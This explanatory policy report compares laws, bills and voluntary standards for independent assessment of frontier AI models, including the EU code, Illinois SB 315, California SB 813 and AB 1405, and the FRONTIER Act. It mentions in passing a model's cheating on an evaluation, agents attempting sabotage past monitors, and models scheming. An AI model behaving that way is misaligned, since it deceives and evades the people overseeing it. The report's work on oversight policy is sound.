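In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but questioned whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would have left out the second point, which matters because a company that crosses a warning threshold without acknowledging it may also be late in taking the precautions meant to follow.

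A reviewer who works from the company's report may not learn about incidents that the company missed or left out. Risk Reports also follow a separate schedule from model launches, so a review may come too late to affect a particular launch. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic's external review policy doesn't require the company to reply.

After outsiders reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. This shows that replying to evaluators is practical. Developers could do the same for every serious outside finding, before release where possible, and still make the final decision themselves. Executives would probably think harder about a warning if they had to sign a public explanation for ignoring it.

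Giving evaluators a veto would be harder to justify at present. A launch shouldn't depend on an evaluator's choice among defensible methods, such as METR's three ways of scoring Sol's cheating. Developers that choose their own evaluators would also have more reason to pick lenient ones if those evaluators could block a release.

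## Laws and standards for outside assessment

None of the leading developers' own policies obliges the company to answer an outside finding. A law could, and several laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 deal with outside assessment. A rule of this kind can do five things:

- require a developer to have an assessment
- guarantee the assessor access
- decide who is qualified to assess
- protect assessors from retaliation
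- let a regulator run its own tests

Rules that require assessments, guarantee access and qualify assessors are each much weaker without the others. If a law requires an assessment but leaves access to negotiation, the assessor may sign a report after seeing very little. If it qualifies assessors but requires no assessments, the state may have a list of experts whom nobody hires.

### Who has to be assessed

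The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined in 2025, so it had to show compliance another way.

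A developer that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. These risks include weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. There are two exceptions. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the whole process, judged by benchmark scores and similar design. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

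A company with a record-breaking model can hardly use the first exception. The second is easier to abuse, because a developer that offers poor terms may well find no evaluator willing to accept them. The European think tank interface wanted a failed four-week search to be the only exception. An early draft of the code named the EU's AI Office as a possible tester before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Some later discussed dropping outside evaluation from the code, but the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that it stayed in.

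Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, enacted in summer 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks the company's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

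Law firms differ slightly on what the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026) ties it to the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the safety policies that developers must publish. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of the models' risks and mitigations, which sounds broader. Under the narrower reading, an auditor could catch a company that had crossed its own warning threshold without admitting it, as METR suspected of Anthropic, but would have to report compliance if the company had set the threshold far too high and then followed it.

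Neither New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, nor California's existing frontier law requires an audit. Both make large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so a developer that used them very little could comply by describing that limited use. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law's audit mandate its most significant departure from the other two.

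The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require "large" developers to have a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

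The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits, and the IVO estimates a 1% chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly since the developer would receive much of the benefit and other people would bear much of the damage. An IVO would also have to forecast benefits, which none of today's evaluators was set up to do.

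Of these rules, only the European code ties outside evaluation to the release of a particular model. The American audits take place at set intervals. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, but a developer could release a model between reports without the IVO's approval.

### What happens to a finding under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose an IVO finds that a company's monitors miss half of its agents' attempts at sabotage. The IVO sends its report to the company and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. Within 14 days, the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publish the report with redactions.

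That would require developers to respond to outside findings, which are now only advice. A company could still reply that it will do nothing, although the government's detailed regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

The process is faster if the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The IVO must refer such a case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days in most cases, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A wilful violation could carry a prison sentence of up to ten years.

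These emergency orders would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to episodes such as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Companies might share bad results more readily if they knew which official could act on them, on what grounds and for how long. But an administration could still cite other grounds for restricting a model.

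### What the assessor may see

An IVO would get "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose narrowly tailored confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit in its report. If the developer refused access, the attorney general could ask a court to order it and seek up to $1 million for each day of refusal. A thirty-day refusal could cost up to $30 million, which is a small sum for a company with more than $5 billion in revenue, but the court order might be a stronger deterrent.

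Transluce can appeal a refusal only within OpenAI, whereas an IVO could turn to the attorney general. Lawyers would still argue over what is reasonably necessary, and the assessor would have to decide whether getting a few files justified a lawsuit against the company that hired it.

Illinois sets access requirements for its auditors, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The European code provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, and the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues are one attempt to define that word. California's AB 1405 does not guarantee auditors access, but it requires a registered auditor's report to list any material gaps in what the auditor could see. Apollo and Transluce negotiated the same remedy at OpenAI. Its weakness in both cases is that readers may skip the caveats.

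### Who may assess

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside assessor.

The enacted text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have some influence on how the state chooses their assessors.

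SB 813 is a modest law because it creates a seal of quality for assessors that developers can ignore. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework, which may be right.

AB 1405 has more force, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge would presumably not count. A review of whether a company had followed its own safety framework might, because California already requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If so, METR might have to register before doing some of the work it does now.

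The enacted text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) contains several safeguards that evaluators have so far adopted voluntarily. A registered auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't audit its own work, which could be a problem for an organisation that had helped design a developer's safety training. It also can't assign an audit to anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months.

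The final rule on later jobs is weaker than an earlier version, which banned auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final rule only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. A researcher could write the report knowing that she could apply for a job at the company the day after signing it.

AB 1405 lets licensed accountants and their firms follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the bill's. This may bring large firms into the market quickly. Accounting's conflict-of-interest rules are much older than any in AI evaluation, but following them doesn't make an accountant competent to judge whether a model is scheming. AB 1405 also requires the people on an audit to collectively have the necessary expertise, although accountants appear able to meet this requirement, too,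 by following their professional standards.

Illinois requires demonstrated competence and screening for conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would impose the strictest requirements. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to show independence from the AI industry as a whole and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. On a strict reading, the independence requirement would exclude Goodfire and Accenture because of their ties to Anthropic, and even METR might have to stop accepting free tokens.

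### Protecting the assessor

A company can retaliate by suing an evaluator for breaking its terms of service, closing her account, declining to invite her again, or dismissing the employee who talked to her. In their public letter of September 2026, the evaluators asked for protection from retaliation. The law protects against some of these risks better than others.

The European code gives evaluators the most direct protection, though it applies to tests of models already on sale. Signatories promise enough independent evaluators free access to those models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally against evaluators for the testing or the published findings, as long as the evaluators act responsibly and do not, for instance, misuse people's data or use their findings as a threat. The company can normally delay publication by no more than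 30 business days. METR had no such assurance in June 2026, when OpenAI could have refused to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It extends to people who work for a company's contractors, so it may protect some of an evaluator's staff as well as the developer's.

Illinois protects developers' employees and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. AB 1405 prohibits an audit firm from punishing an employee who reports that the firm broke the rules. That would help a junior auditor whose boss had told her to drop a finding, but it wouldn't help a firm that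 loses a client.

The FRONTIER Act has no section on retaliation, although the June 2026 draft it grew from had one on whistleblowers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This is a weakness because the bill depends on IVOs talking frankly with a developer's staff. It would give no new protection to an employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

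The bill limits lawsuits against IVOs over catastrophes. If a model kills people after an IVO has assessed it, victims could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. A developer could still replace an IVO after a harsh report, unless regulations prevented it.

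### A regulator's own tests

Among these instruments, only the EU AI Act gives a regulator clear power to test models itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

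Under the EU AI Act, a refusal like the ones UK AISI reportedly met in September would be unlawful if the Commission had made a valid request. However, the Commission needs grounds for each evaluation, and the Act doesn't require developers to wait for one before releasing a model. The Commission also needs people who can carry out the evaluations. METR already advises the European AI Office on loss of control, which suggests the office will depend on private evaluators for some of its expertise.

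The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to reproduce an IVO's findings, and read the unredacted report and its supporting material. But the IVO would do the testing, and CAISI's access to unreleased models would still depend on voluntary agreements.

### The White House Accord and AEF-1

Six companies, including OpenAI, have signed the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Its provision on evaluators is a commitment to hire an external auditor, which the companies later agreed to do by the end of December 2026. The commitment alone doesn't determine what the auditor may examine, which standards she applies, who else may pay her, or whether anyone outside the company will read her report. A company could apparently satisfy it by hiring a firm to check a single written policy.

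The commitment seems flexible, since OpenAI presented its four embedded pilots as a way of meeting it. The pilots differ from a conventional audit, though they may be more useful.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, and apply it to themselves. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

Evaluators should disclose their conflicts of interest. AB 1405 goes further and forbids an audit if the conflict is serious enough. Disclosure suits a small field better, because a ban might leave nobody to test for a particular danger, but readers then have to judge how much a conflict matters.

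The standard's condition on access gives an evaluator a reason to turn down an assignment with too little access, but it can't make a developer offer more. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's demands can approach another that hasn't adopted the standard, so the standard works only if most good evaluators adopt it.

Developers and evaluators have disagreed most about transparency. A shared minimum standard should make it easier for a small evaluator to object to a contract that lets the company approve the evaluator's text, because the evaluator can point to a common rule without seeming difficult. But no court or regulator enforces the standard.

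AEF-1 could still gain some legal weight. The Illinois law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. Frontier AI lacks such standards and will need them before 2028, and courts and officials tend to look first at what the profession already does.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that the government is short of money and skilled staff. Private bodies can recruit more easily, and they can change a test within a week if a new model makes it useless, whereas a regulation may take years to revise. The government keeps control by licensing the verifiers and checking their work.

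Its supporters also want IVOs to compete. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a bill to build a competitive marketplace. If two IVOs test for scheming and one finds problems the other missed, the government can learn which methods work and require everyone to use them.

Competition is also the main problem, because the developer picks the IVO and pays it, as the plants did in Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits. The FRONTIER Act would adopt one remedy from the experiment there fairly directly, since the Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first. An IVO could also lose its licence over a bad assessment, which partly substitutes for the experiment's practice of paying auditors according to their accuracy. The Act has no equivalent of the experiment's random assignment of auditors or payment from a central pool.

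The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fail the adequacy test, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. An IVO can protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness. That would help against rubber-stamping, but the developer might then receive so many recommendations that it can't tell which ones matter.

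Immunity from lawsuits has the opposite effect. Some limit on liability is sensible, given AVERI's concern that small firms will refuse the most dangerous assignments, but the bill's limit is very generous. A careless IVO would owe the victims nothing, and the threat of losing its licence after a disaster would do little to deter a firm that was ready to leave the business. Capping damages and requiring insurance would keep firms in the market and give insurers a reason to check the firms' work.

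A liability shield for developers would be more troubling, because it would give them a reason to pay for the IVO's approval. An early version of SB 813 might have protected developers from liability when certified models were involved in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). The enacted law drops this protection and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This rule is better because a company gets some credit for a serious audit and a jury can ignore a weak one. The FRONTIER Act has no such shield for developers.

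There may also be too few qualified firms. The bill seems to allow for this, because the duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. If no applicant qualifies, very large developers have no duty to retain one. An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so one organisation could lead and hire SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking, which would make good use of existing evaluators. But subcontractors must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, and every strict rule on independence shrinks an already tiny market. The Government Accountability Office would have to report each year on the number of IVOs and how independent they are.

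Licensing would also give politicians a new way to influence evaluators, because the commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. An administration that removed CAISI's director after four days could find a pretext to deny or revoke the licence of an evaluator it disliked.

### Should the government test the models itself?

A government body that tests models directly does not need a client, can use classified knowledge and, under a law like Europe's, can insist on access. It can also test competing models in the same way, which is hard for private evaluators whose contracts differ.

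A government body is subject to political pressure, as CAISI's recent history shows. Legislators control its budget, and some may have a large data centre in their district. If one agency is the only tester and its method has a blind spot, the same flaw could go undetected in every model. Compulsory access might also make companies less willing to volunteer problems that nobody has asked about.

A government should test for weapons and serious hacking, because it knows things about them that outsiders don't and because a mistake could kill people before a court could act. Private assessors are better placed to spend months inside a company studying its training and monitoring. The weakest system would be one in which developers choose their private assessors and the government can't check those assessors. Most of the United States is roughly in that position at the end of 2026.

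### What the main parties support

Fathom has been the most active promoter of IVOs. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names it as SB 813's sponsor, meaning the outside group that promoted the bill. Fathom also supports the FRONTIER Act. AVERI's proposals concern the depth and funding of audits more than the licensing of auditors.

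Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the European code. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term, while OpenAI wants several assessors to divide up its safety cases. OpenAI's plan resembles the FRONTIER Act's system of subcontractors, except that OpenAI itself would coordinate the work. Neither company's position commits it to accept an assessor it didn't choose.

Some of the software industry is against even mild rules. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405 in an earlier form.

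The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic backers (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if this Congress ends in January without passing it. Democrats will then take over the House, according to Broadband Breakfast (*Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Trahan, who introduced the bill with Obernolte, is a Democrat, so someone will probably reintroduce a version of it.

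The hardest dispute will be over state laws. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in auditing, transparency or incident reporting. It would probably block Illinois's audit requirement, though the state could argue that a duty enacted before the federal law isn't new. California's two laws are more likely to survive, because SB 813 requires nothing of developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, had already called the earlier draft's limits on state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If Congress removed Illinois's duty and then delayed the federal licences, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

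| Instrument | Requires assessment | Access | Who may assess | Protection | Regulator's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | "Appropriate" access; free access to some evaluators after release | Qualified, independent evaluators | No retaliatory lawsuits over responsible tests of released models; whistleblower law | Yes, since August 2026 |
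| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Yes | Competent auditor without a financial interest | For developers' employees | None apparent |
| California SB 813 | No | No | State designates IVOs; criteria due by 2028 | None | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No, but auditors must report gaps | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | For auditors' own staff | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No rule | None | None apparent |
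| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly audit; IVO as well for the largest developers | Yes, with fines and court orders for the largest | Federally licensed IVOs; competent auditors for the yearly audit | Immunity for IVOs over catastrophes; nothing on retaliation | No, but can order extra assessments |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise to hire an external auditor | Apparently left to each company | Apparently left to each company | None apparent | No |
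| AEF-1 | No | A minimum that evaluators ask for | Evaluators disclose conflicts | No legal force | No |
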